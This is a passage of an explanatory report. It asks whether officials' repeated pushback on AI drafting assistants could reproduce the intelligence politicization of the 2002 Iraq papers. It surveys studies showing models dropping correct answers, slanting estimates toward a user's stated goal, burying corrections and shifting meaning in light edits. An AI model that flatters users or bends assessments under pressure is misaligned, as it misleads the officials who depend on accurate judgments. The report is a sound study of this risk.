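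Many researchers blame the preference ratings used in training. A rater who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may prefer the reply that agrees with him, and training on thousands of such choices teaches a model to agree. Sharma and colleagues found that people's preferences did favor agreement, and considered this one cause of sycophancy. If this explanation is right, base models should resist pushback, and the problem should appear with preference training.

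Yao and colleagues could test three base models in conversation. After an empty challenge, these models kept at least 80 percent of their right answers in nearly every group, and almost all of their most certain ones. Every chat model gave up more right answers than the base model it came from, at every level of certainty. But the effect of each training stage varied between model families. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning caved the most, and preference optimisation reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, the cave rate rose at every stage. Preference ratings can therefore increase caving, but they can't be the only cause. Some of the example conversations used in fine-tuning may show assistants apologising and changing their answers, though Yao and colleagues did not test this.

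Other researchers disagree about base models. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models with 3 or 4 billion parameters dropped about half their answers under an empty challenge. Yao and colleagues suggest that such studies differ partly in how they get a base model to hold a conversation. Their own evidence on base models is also limited, because they had to leave out OLMo-2's base model after it stopped giving usable answers in the second turn.

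Their study also separates giving way in conversation from believing a claim that was in the prompt from the start. Base models already believed such claims, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept that ranking but made the models much firmer, increasing the lead of their preferred answer by 2 to 20 times. A firmer model changes its answer less often, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

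Research on the internal workings of models helps to explain why resistance to one kind of pushback doesn't carry over to the other. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they swapped the output of individual heads between conversations to see which swaps changed the answer.

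When the user named an answer, a small group of heads in the early layers passed it on before the model had retrieved its own. Switching these heads off removed most of the agreement in one model and barely affected its accuracy on ordinary questions. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", a largely different group mattered. Some of these heads held the original correct answer and seemed to suppress it, which allowed the model to give another. So models seem to move toward an answer the user names, and away from their own when the user names none. That would fit the scattered answers that Tran saw after challenges like "Are you sure?"

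Aamir and Bin Adil tried to remove this behavior directly by looking for a single pattern of activity that appears when a model is about to give in to pushback. They found no usable pattern in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the pattern reduced how often the model gave in by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. Deleting the equivalent pattern in a Llama model of similar size had no detectable effect.

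Lee steered Qwen3-4B's internal activity toward keeping its answer, and caving fell from 6.1 percent to zero. But corrections also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, so accuracy did not improve. Lee ran this test without letting the model reason, and found elsewhere that caving and correcting share an internal signal when replies are cut short but not when the model can finish. This fits the resolution of the conflict with Tran, that without room to reason a model can't tell a good reason to change from a bad one, so the two kinds of change rise and fall together.

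### Questions without a known right answer

Nearly all of these tests depend on questions that have one right answer. The answer to an intelligence question, such as whether a neighbouring state is arming a militia, may be impossible to check for years. Two of the 2026 studies avoided this problem by measuring how much a user changes the model's answer, rather than whether the new answer is better.

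Huang and Zhang mostly used 240 short moral stories and asked models whether the narrator had done something wrong. They first asked each model about each story 21 times, and treated the story as a close call for that model if its answers were evenly split. Stating the opposite opinion moved the models about 40 points more on close calls than on stories where all 21 answers had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 moved 26 points on average, but 92 points on its ten closest calls. Claude Opus 5 didn't move on either kind of story.

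Many intelligence judgments are close calls, which is why officials argue about them. If a model also treats them as close calls, the average rates at which models give up correct answers in trivia tests will underestimate how easily an official could change its answer. But some models are confident about questions that experts find hard, and such a model might keep its answer because it is overconfident.

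The same researchers tested whether a written argument protects a judgment. They added a short justification to the model's earlier answer, then objected to it. The argument reduced the effect of the user's opinion by only 3 points on average. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no reasoning protected the answer nearly as well. On a separate set of arithmetic questions, a worked solution could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. A long, well-argued draft may therefore be harder to change without being more reliable.

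In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) studied leading questions, which officials can ask before a model has given any answer. He asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and compared a neutral question with versions that ended in "right?" or "maybe?". Both options were reasonable, so any change in agreement came from the wording.

Agreement was higher after "maybe?" than after "right?" in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 points on average. Newer models often agreed less after "right?" than after the neutral question. Among Anthropic's models, the difference went from 7 points more agreement in Claude 3 Haiku to 39 points less in Claude Sonnet 5.5. This apparent resistance to users who want a yes depended on phrasing. When users wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose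 in all but one of the models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly. The "right?" effect was also far larger when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?".

A minister who tells a drafting assistant "we've concluded that they're arming the militia" is more like the user who has settled on Luna than the user who ends with "right?". If the pattern carries over, models that seem to have learned to resist leading questions would still agree with him. But Parikh's models could answer only yes or no, the questions were about taste and everyday decisions, and a "no" might have been a refusal to choose.

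The tests also provide little evidence about the changes that mattered most in the Iraq papers. If an assessment kept its main judgment but lost a caveat or gained a weak report near the top, a multiple-choice test would record no change. It would also miss a draft that went from "probably not" to "possibly", because neither phrase is an answer choice. The closest evidence comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, whose judge also checked whether models weighed evidence for and against the user's view by the same standard. Without the accuracy instruction, models failed to do so in 18 percent of the sycophancy conversations on average, and in 16 percent they gave praise or blame that the facts did not support. The ombudsman's definition of politicization would cover some of these failures, even where the main conclusion was sound.

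Most of the tests also have the model answer from memory, while a drafting assistant usually has reports to work from. This could make it steadier, since it can check the text. But Tran found that adding text can also make answers worse. He inserted one sentence from a search of reference documents into the conversation. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 percent of the stubborn mistakes. Sentences that didn't contain it corrected few, and they made 22 to 70 percent of the previously right answers wrong, depending on the model. In the militia example, an official who pastes in a new but irrelevant report, thinking it will help, could lead the assistant to abandon a sound judgment.

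Nobody could calculate a cave rate for that judgment without knowing whether the change was a correction, which would not be known yet. An agency could still use Huang and Zhang's matched control by running the same request with and without the official's objection and comparing the drafts. If "probably not" became "possibly" only in the draft with the objection, and the objection contained no evidence, the change came from the objection.

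## Does pushback on a drafting assistant reproduce the mechanism, and does it work faster?

Pushback on a drafting assistant can change a text in some of the ways that repeated questioning changed the Iraq papers, and each round takes minutes instead of days or weeks. But nobody appears to have published a test of an intelligence drafting assistant under repeated questioning by a senior official. The evidence comes from experiments with business reports, student essays, statistics and trivia, so applying it to intelligence is an inference. Some of it also differs from the Iraq pattern, because models that have to revise a report may add caveats instead of dropping them.

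### What the agencies have announced

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the tools would help "draft key judgments", edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the professional rules for sound analysis, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Drafting and thinking will be hard to separate, because a key judgment is a paper's main conclusion, and choosing between "probably not" and "possibly" is part of both.

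Ellis expects the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico report, adds that the tools will help verify findings and that humans will still make the important decisions.

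Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor describes it as a report written without human involvement, while Defense One says only that AI generated it. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject or says whether an analyst checked it or a customer read it. The deputy director's statement is evidence that the CIA produced one such report, but not that analysts routinely draft this way. The agency's 300 or so AI projects don't show that either, since they include work such as translation and data processing.

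Less is public about other agencies. Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024, but doesn't say what for. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the US intelligence agencies to buy and deploy AI faster (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*), and the National Security Agency plans a new centre devoted to it. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). These announcements show that the agencies intend to move quickly, but not how often analysts draft with AI or how many times they send a draft back.

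Ellis also wants several suppliers, so that no single company can constrain the agency. Some models abandon correct answers far more often than others when challenged, so changing suppliers could make drafts easier or harder to change through pushback, even if nobody intended that.

### Analyst and model at each step

The table sets the process described in the Iraq papers beside its nearest equivalent in a chat.

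| Step | Analyst | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Selective challenge | Customers mostly reopen unwelcome papers | The same customers choose which drafts to reject |
| New searches | Each search takes staff time and may turn up a false lead | A tool with search can look again within minutes; one without it can only reword |
| Anticipation | She learns what customers want from speeches and earlier questions, and remembers it | It responds to preferences in the conversation, and a new chat normally starts without them |
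| Drift in the text | Caveats disappear and weak reports enter while the judgment stays | Experiments find changes in caveats and tone, and sometimes in meaning |
| Brakes | Expertise, colleagues, coordination, complaint, resignation | Training, instructions and the judgment of the user |

Selective challenge carries over to drafting assistants almost unchanged because it depends on the customer. A minister who reopened only unwelcome papers will probably reject only unwelcome drafts.

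Deep research agents could make new searches a bigger problem. These systems use a language model to search for sources, read them and write a long report with citations. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes one that plans, searches and writes from scratch each time it receives feedback. If such an agent searched intelligence files after every objection, each round would carry the risk Pillar described, of turning up a meaningless link. A caveat in the first report would also survive only if the agent wrote it again. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), whose subtitle calls these agents unreliable at revising reports over several turns, points out that existing benchmarks score only the first report.

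A model can also respond to a preference before anyone has objected to a draft. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models the same invented data on hospital prices before and after mergers, with a built-in price rise that averaged about 4 percent by the end of the period. One request was simply to determine the effect. Another began, "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". With that wording, several of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, estimated a much smaller rise than with the neutral request. The models that were most accurate with the neutral request often shifted most.

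A model might reasonably take "I want to show" as a request to build a case, as a lawyer would. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present its findings sympathetically without changing its estimate. Their result is hard to reconcile with Aamir and Bin Adil's finding that larger models cope better with pushback. But a goal stated in advance and an objection to a finished answer are different kinds of pressure, and a model could resist one and yield to the other.

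### Where the likeness fails

An analyst may give way to protect her career or because she is worn out. If those were the main causes, a drafting assistant should be safer than an analyst, because a model has no career and doesn't tire. But the models in the hospital experiment shifted their estimates with nothing at stake, which counts against this. People's answers also vary without a career motive. Allen and Peterson cite a study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data and reached answers ranging from slightly lower odds of an outcome to almost three times the odds, so a changed answer doesn't prove that anyone gave in.

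An analyst remembers that a customer has already asked four times, but the customer can close a chat with an AI assistant and start another. Restarting is a useful check, because the new draft won't reflect his earlier objections. But he can also keep restarting until he likes the result. If one draft in ten says "possibly" instead of "probably not", ten attempts will probably produce at least one that does, just as repeated searches of the files tend to turn up a false lead.

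Phrasing also matters more to a model than to an analyst. An analyst would hear much the same displeasure in "Are you sure?" and "I think it's the other one", but Huang and Zhang found that a model that keeps its answer after one of these may change it after the other.

The biggest difference is that the analysts had more ways to resist pressure. In 2002 the CIA's analysts could refuse a change, complain to the ombudsman or threaten to resign. A model can refuse inside the chat, but it can't take the disagreement to a colleague, and the user can ask a different model. Any further check depends on the user.

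### What revision does to a draft

In the Iraq papers, the text around a judgment often changed more than the judgment did. Few experiments have tested whether models revise in this way. In the closest one, *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), models acting as researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager wrote business reports on 43 laptops from product listings and customer reviews. Each laptop got two reports, one in which the manager could only comment and one in which the manager could reject work and require a revision, at most twice.

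First drafts were much the same whether or not the manager could require revisions. After the manager sent work back, the writer usually kept its text and softened it. The median revised draft preserved 88 percent of the previous one, and none was a substantial rewrite, but second drafts contained about 2 more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words. The finished reports contained 5.0 hedging words per 1,000 when managers could require revisions, against 3.3 when they could not. The product facts hardly changed, and 85 of the 86 reports restated every listed specification correctly.

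The effect of a caveat depends on which judgment it qualifies. In 2002, caveats disappeared from the public paper on Iraq's weapons, but adding them can also favour a minister's view. If he rejects "the neighbour is probably not arming the militia" and the next draft says that it "may not be", the extra caution has moved the text toward his view. Dropping caveats would help him only if the draft already agreed with him.

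Model judges rated the revised reports as less useful and less clear, but two human raters disagreed about which reports were better. Counting hedging words also doesn't separate honest uncertainty from evasion. And the manager named something to fix, so the instructions were not empty challenges. The clearest finding is that the writers changed their text on request even though Agachan and colleagues set no penalty for ignoring the manager.

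The direction of the change seems to depend on what the user asks for. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model summaries of four invented studies with four different instructions, 30 times for each combination. With a neutral instruction, its reports on a study with a real effect averaged 4.6 hedging words. The average fell to 2.0 when the model was told to find every possible sign of a meaningful result, and rose to 9.6 when it was told to be brutally critical.

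The study that had reliably found no effect gives the closest parallel to the Iraq papers. When the user wanted the strongest positive case, all 30 reports still correctly concluded that there was no effect. But a model acting as judge found a slanted tone in 90 percent of them, which a comparison of the conclusions alone would have missed.

Conclusions did change in other cases. Under the critical instruction, 29 of the 30 reports on the real effect cast unjustified doubt on it. When the study was too small to settle the question and the user wanted a positive result, all 30 reports were wrong. Most stated too firmly that there was no effect, so the instruction made the model overconfident without making it agree with the user.

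The study with a flaw that explained away its apparent effect was the hardest to misreport, and none of its 120 reports reached a wrong conclusion under any instruction. A drafting assistant might likewise resist pushback when one report plainly rules out the official's view, as photographs can rule out a meeting, but many intelligence questions are more like the study that was too small. These results come from one unnamed model replying once to blunt instructions, and the judge's labels are not fully reliable, because the judge often marked the same report as both factually wrong and wrong only in tone. Counting caveats wouldn't be enough to detect a slant, because an instruction to be completely honest also reduced the hedging words, from 6.8 to 1.6 in reports on the too-small study.

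Even a request for light editing can change what a text claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's feedback. They then compared the results with the students' own revisions, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The students' revisions shifted the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked to correct only the grammar.

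One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, dropped "perhaps", reversed the comparison so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits, and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. It made these changes without any pushback from the user. An analyst who asked for a quick tidy-up could lose a caveat in the same way, without any pressure from a customer. The models in this test were small and are no longer current. A similarity score doesn't measure whether a change matters, so the example is more informative than the average score.

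In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side were nearly 70 percent more common among people who relied heavily on a model. The researchers randomly assigned access to a model, but participants chose how much to use it, so some heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

Models that check drafts could add a bias of their own. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that three commercial models, acting as reviewers of 504 research papers, gave lower scores when researchers added hedging words to confident versions or emphatic words to cautious ones. The models therefore weren't simply rewarding confidence. If the CIA's AI coworkers share this bias when they compare drafts with tradecraft standards, they will penalise papers for admitting uncertainty, which those papers are supposed to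 do.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would put a doubtful report into a paper because a customer wanted it there, which is what Levin says happened in 2002. Tran found that irrelevant sentences can make a model abandon right answers, which suggests that weak material affects its answers once a user supplies it. It is unknown whether an assistant would keep the warning about the source.

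### Readers can miss the model's objection

A model that does disagree may do it so politely that the official doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant rated the accuracy of five false statements. For each one, they then read a model's reply to a student who had repeated the statement while asking for study resources, and rated the statement again. Some participants read replies that corrected the error outright, while others read replies that corrected it only indirectly, affirmed it before correcting it indirectly, or only affirmed it.

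Among English and German speakers, only outright corrections reliably changed people's minds. Even after reading one, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 47 percent of the time and German speakers 44 percent. After an indirect correction, both groups did so 29 percent of the time. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed the statement before correcting it had a significant effect.

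The layout of the replies probably contributed. Replies to requests for information averaged 47 lines, and a correction took up only two or three of those lines. Across seven models, about two-thirds of such replies contained a correction, but 29 percent of all replies mixed correction with praise or agreement. The models also tended to correct self-described professors less directly than students, and objected less to a false claim from a textbook than to one from a friend.

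The same could happen to a minister who asks an assistant to list the neighbour's arms shipments to the militia. The reply might call his concern important, describe the two unconfirmed reports at length and mention in its thirtieth line that neither came from a good source. He could leave the chat more convinced than before, even though a researcher would score the reply as a correction. Officials know their subjects better than crowdworkers know exam questions, so they may read more carefully. But an official who has already taken a position may be harder to correct than someone with no stake in the answer. The groups were small, about 25 people each if the researchers divided participants evenly, and responses within each group varied widely.

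### How much faster?

The CIA's last paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda, in January 2003, came seven months after its June 2002 paper. In a chat, an official can get through five rounds of objections in about 15 minutes, allowing one minute for each revision and two for the official to read and reply. The one-minute figure comes from Agachan and colleagues' experiment, in which teams took three and a half minutes to research and write a report when the manager could only comment. Letting the manager require revisions added 72 seconds on average, or about a minute per revision if the revisions account for all the extra time.

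Seven months is too long for a fair comparison because it covers the research and coordination for several papers. At the weekly pace of requests that Pillar described, five rounds take five weeks, which is still far longer than a 15-minute chat. But analysts used some of that time to search files and consult colleagues, and the January paper included new information from detainees. During the chat, new evidence arrives only if the official supplies it or the tool searches for it.

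More rounds per hour matter only if each round can change the answer. The accuracy model used earlier for analysts can estimate how much they matter from measured cave and correction rates, assuming the customer's preferred answer is right half the time. The last column shows how often the final answer agrees with the customer. Agreement starts at 50 percent in every row.

| Source of the rates | Accuracy before | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Agreement with the customer after 5 |
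|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran, Qwen2.5-7B, short trivia answers | 60% | 45% | 41% | 91% |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B, exam questions, short replies | 66% | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B, exam questions, long replies | 66% | 69% | 65% | 83% |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B, school science, long replies | 86% | 88% | 86% | 64% |

When the model has room to reason, one challenge improves its accuracy, and five return it roughly to where it started. But its answers still move toward the customer's view. In the third row, five challenges leave accuracy almost unchanged but raise agreement with him from 50 to 83 percent. They correct nearly all the wrong answers that contradicted his view and overturn about half of the right answers that contradicted it.

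These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each round has the same effect. Tran found that repeating a request fixed almost nothing that the first request had missed. If corrections stop after the first round but the model keeps giving up right answers at the same rate, accuracy in the third row falls to 56 percent after five rounds. If both stop after the first round, it stays at 69 percent. Later rounds probably still have an effect when the customer brings something new each time. In Guo and colleagues' medical tests, where each turn suggested another wrong answer, the chance of a switch accumulated from turn to turn, and Qwen 3 32B ended 40 to 60 points less accurate than when it saw all the options at once.

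The tests also allowed more than two answers, so a model that drops a right answer won't always adopt the one the customer wants. The agreement figures are therefore probably too high for such questions. They also come from small models, so Pulipaka and colleagues' five-message conversations are a better guide to current ones. If failures were spread evenly over the five messages, GPT-6 Astra would fail at about 6 percent of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 18 percent with an ordinary prompt. With an instruction to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's rate would be under 1 percent. Those failures include faults other than giving way, and the researchers picked difficult conversations.

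Pushback works faster on a drafting assistant than on an analyst only because a customer can complete more rounds of questioning in a day. Nobody has shown that the assistant changes its answer more in each round. People in the suggestibility experiments changed their answers at rates within the range for language models, but the tasks were too different to tell which group changes its answers more.

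### Who is at the keyboard

Most of the usual safeguards remain when an analyst uses the assistant. She has read the reports, so she can notice when a caveat has gone. Doctors make similar checks when software listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that in passages they replaced, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging expressions and added 10,381. They also put many more into text that they inserted. The clinicians had seen the patient and were editing their own notes. The figures show that experts don't simply accept a draft's level of certainty, but not whether each change made a note more accurate.

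Expertise protects an analyst less if she already knows what the minister wants. She might ask the assistant for "the strongest case that shipments are taking place" because she expects him to ask for it. The minister has not sent anything back, and the assistant has done what she asked. She has anticipated his request herself, and the assistant only saves her the time of writing the slanted version.

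A manager knows less than an analyst about the individual reports but has more power over the final text. Before drafting assistants, a manager who disliked a draft had to return it to someone who could object. Even the managers who finished the June 2002 paper without the regional office's agreement needed analysts to write it. With an assistant, a manager could revise the paper himself and send it to coordination the same afternoon. The other agencies could still object at that stage, unless the paper was a short memo that didn't need their agreement.

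An assistant can let a customer do without the analyst. Martin, writing in *ai and expertise* under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a delegation in which officials who can't attend a foreign government's meetings or watch its missiles have others collect the information and interpret it. An official who pastes a finished paper into an assistant and asks for a different reading takes back the interpretation without having collected the information. Feith's staff did much the same in 2002, but they needed several people and months of work to produce their briefing, and they had to present it to Tenet, who could have objected.

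The CIA has described its AI coworkers as tools for analysts, so a customer using one directly is hypothetical. But any official with access to an assistant approved for classified papers could question it about an assessment, and the analyst who wrote the assessment might never know.

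## Does questioning a drafting assistant leave less of a record?

Whether repeatedly questioning a drafting assistant leaves less of a record than repeatedly questioning an analyst depends mostly on whether the agency keeps the chat log and whether investigators can obtain it. A complete log would be better evidence than anything investigators had for 2002, because it would contain every objection and every draft in order. Without the log, they might have only the finished paper and its author's account. US rules allow agencies to keep such logs but largely leave the decision to them, and little is public about what classified systems store.

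### What investigators of 2002 could use

Investigators worked largely from documents officials had written for one another. They saw the Pentagon analyst's advice to ignore the CIA's interpretation because she had put it in writing and Feith had passed it to Rumsfeld. In August 2002 two of Feith's staff wrote a critique of the CIA's next draft, complaining that it made "no mention of the key issue of Atta". The documents also recorded the changes Feith's staff requested, so Levin's staff could check each request against the finished paper.

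The briefing slides were useful because more than one version survived. The Pentagon gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a single version in February 2004. Levin then learned that different audiences had seen different slides, asked for every version and received three in May. They differed in more than 35 places, from single words to whole slides. The Pentagon said most of the differences were work in progress, and Levin accepted that some might be. But he could show, without relying on anyone's memory of the briefings, that the slide calling the Prague meeting a "known" contact was in the White House version and missing from the CIA's.

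Other evidence came from witnesses. An analyst's complaint had led the ombudsman to interview colleagues, and Senate investigators spoke to eight of the twelve people at the 20 August coordination meeting, so they could compare accounts.

### What they lacked

Levin opened his inquiry on 27 June 2003, ten months after that meeting. He had planned a broad review of prewar intelligence, but it narrowed partly because the government limited what it would hand over. His report ends with a list of material he requested and didn't receive, including two binders that officials were reviewing for executive privilege (the president's claim to keep internal advice confidential) and messages about Iraq and al-Qaeda from Feith's staff to other agencies. Levin counted "at least" 32 requested changes, and those messages could contain more.

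Some of the most important exchanges were conversations. Clarke's account of President Bush's requests comes from his memoir. Tenet and Shelton remember differently what she said at the August briefing, and a recording would have settled the matter. Even when a document survives, it may be unclear who read it. In early 2002 two consultants to Feith finished a briefing for Rumsfeld of more than 150 pages on terrorist networks and their sponsors, but Levin could not tell whether Rumsfeld ever saw it.

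The record is weakest on repeated questioning. The ombudsman had to guess how often people who spoke of pressure meant repeated questioning, and nobody seems to have kept a list of who asked what, when, and which answer came before.

### The Venezuela assessment of 2025

A more recent dispute left a better record because the official who wanted changes asked for them by email. On 15 March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport people accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The law appears to require a link to a foreign government, and Trump declared that the gang was acting partly at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela.

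US intelligence agencies had already reached the opposite conclusion. In a memo of 26 February, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government did not control the gang, although the FBI partly dissented. The New York Times reported the memo's existence on 20 March. Four days later Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, sent the article to Michael Collins, the council's acting head, and several others. According to Savage, Barnes and Haberman, who reported the emails in the New York Times, Kent said it was necessary to "rethink" the assessment and wanted a new one reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the week.

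On 3 April Kent told a group of officials that the paper needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. In a long email the same day, he asked for an outright statement that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela, and said the context about what the agencies knew of the relationship could come afterwards. Pillar's point about analysts arguing over which judgment comes first applies here, since the paper could keep every fact and still leave a hurried reader with a different message. Kent also wanted more about President Biden's border policy. He wrote that some people might see his request as political, "but it's not". Collins agreed to some edits over the next day.

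The council issued its second memo on 7 April without changing its main judgment. It wrote that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. It added that the leadership "probably sometimes tolerates" the gang's presence in Venezuela. In *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls that an extraordinarily weak phrase for an intelligence paper.

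The judgment survived, so this was not politicization in the narrow sense. It may still meet the ombudsman's definition, depending on which edits Collins accepted and why, but the press accounts don't list the edits. The government released the second memo on 5 May under freedom-of-information law, but the public knew the first only through newspaper reports. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the two texts the way Levin's staff had compared requests with a finished paper.

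A spokesperson for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called the timeline "false and fabricated" and blamed the "deep state", according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Why An Email By US Intel Chief's Aide On Venezuelan Gang Raised* (2025). Kent's defenders said he had wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. Harding describes a similar innocent explanation, in which interviews with detained migrants had produced new information since February.

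The published evidence doesn't fit that explanation well. In the quoted parts of the emails, Kent argues from common sense and border policy and doesn't mention a new report. The FBI had already dissented from the first memo, and its dissent in the second relied on reporting "as of February 2024". But the newspapers quoted only parts of the emails, and Harding herself could not tell which draft Kent meant when he mentioned rewriting.

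The emails reached outsiders quickly because Kent had written to several people, who passed them on. The Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner (2025), says in *Statement of Intelligence Vice Chairman Warner on Confirmation of Joe Kent* that the committee had copies by 21 May, less than two months after Kent's first request. The emails did not stop Kent's promotion, and on 30 July the Senate confirmed him as head of the National Counterterrorism Center by 52 votes to 44. Gabbard had removed Collins and his deputy in May, and ODNI accused both of politicizing intelligence, an allegation Harding finds extremely hard to believe.

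The removals may also have discouraged analysts from writing some assessments, an effect that would not show in emails or leave drafts to compare. Two former officials and a serving one said in The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, though they did not name the topics.

### What a chat log could show

If the minister had sent his three requests about the militia to a drafting assistant, a complete log would contain the first "probably not", his request to look again, and the draft in which the warning about the source disappeared. An investigator could see at once whether he had supplied any evidence. She could also rerun the request without his objection, if the agency had recorded which model he used and still had access to it.

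Logs from many sessions would be even more useful. Pillar's view that officials challenge intelligence in only one direction is based on his memory. With a year of logs, an investigator could count how often an official rejected welcome and unwelcome drafts, and how often each kind changed.

The log would still not show motive. An analyst who asks for the strongest case that shipments are taking place could be testing the argument or trying to anticipate the minister, and her prompt would be the same in both cases.

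An agency can also end up with no log. Some tools let users switch logging on or off. A user might delete a conversation or hold it in a personal account the agency can't see. If he then pasted the last draft into a paper, nothing in the text would show that he had rejected four earlier ones.

Without a log, an investigator could ask only the person who questioned the assistant, unless someone else had seen an earlier draft. The 2002 complaint to the ombudsman came from an analyst who disagreed with colleagues. Someone who has questioned an assistant until it changed a draft has no such colleague to complain, and little reason to report himself.

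### Records law

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and essential transactions. A document made or received in the course of public business is a federal record only if the agency has preserved it, or has reason to preserve it, for its value as evidence or information.

The National Archives' current advice on chats is in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to agencies on 21 August 2026. Using an AI tool doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or stored it in its own systems. Saved prompts are likely to be records if employees circulate them or use them for official purposes beyond their own convenience. Unused answers and logs that an employee keeps only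 to refresh her memory probably aren't records. If a company such as OpenAI holds the chat only on its own platform, the agency hasn't necessarily "received" it.

An official who rejects four drafts and files the fifth has therefore created at least one record, the fifth. The agency might treat the first four as preliminary drafts that he never circulated, which need not be records. Even if they are records, they may be "intermediary" ones, which the agency can destroy once the next document exists. It can delete "transitory" records, those needed for less than 180 days, as soon as nobody needs them. If officials had questioned an assistant in August 2002 and the agency had classed the log as transitory, the agency could have deleted it by mid-February 2003, four months before Levin began his inquiry.

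An agency could read the rules more strictly and decide that it needs to keep the official's prompts, because it relied on the fifth draft and the prompts explain why that draft differs from the first. In a comparable example from the National Archives, staff who use AI to search for documents under a freedom-of-information request may have to save their prompts in case they must later describe the search under oath. But each agency decides for itself whether it needs to keep prompts.

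These rules treat a private chat much like an analyst's rough notes, which also need not be records if she never circulates them. Drafts from 2002 became evidence largely because officials had to send them to someone. An assistant lets one person go through the same rounds of revision without sending a draft to anyone else.

Some agencies ask for more. U.S. Army guidance issued in August 2025 requires the owners of the Army's AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate, and it covers users' prompts as well as the replies (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army warned that these systems could also help people get around records rules on a large scale.

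### One minister's chatbot history

In Britain, New Scientist used freedom-of-information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The magazine believed its request was the world's first test of whether such laws cover chatbot conversations (Willison, 2025, *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*).

On 11 February 2025, officials refused a request for a full export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). They accepted a later, narrower request for the prompts he had written as Secretary of State and the answers he received. The department's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), published on 11 March, contains seven questions and their answers, on subjects from podcasts to antimatter.

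In the release, Kyle asked ChatGPT what digital inclusion means and then asked for its definition, and he got much the same answer both times. He may have found the first answer too long, or he may have forgotten it weeks later. Readers can't tell, because the release has no dates and doesn't mark where one conversation ended and another began. Someone also had to decide which chats he had held as a minister, and outsiders can't check that choice.

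The case shows that a determined requester can obtain an official's chats, at least when the official has said publicly that he uses a chatbot. It's a weak guide to intelligence work, because the questions were harmless and the chatbot was public.

### Intelligence standards

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main US directive on the subject, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. The rule doesn't apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

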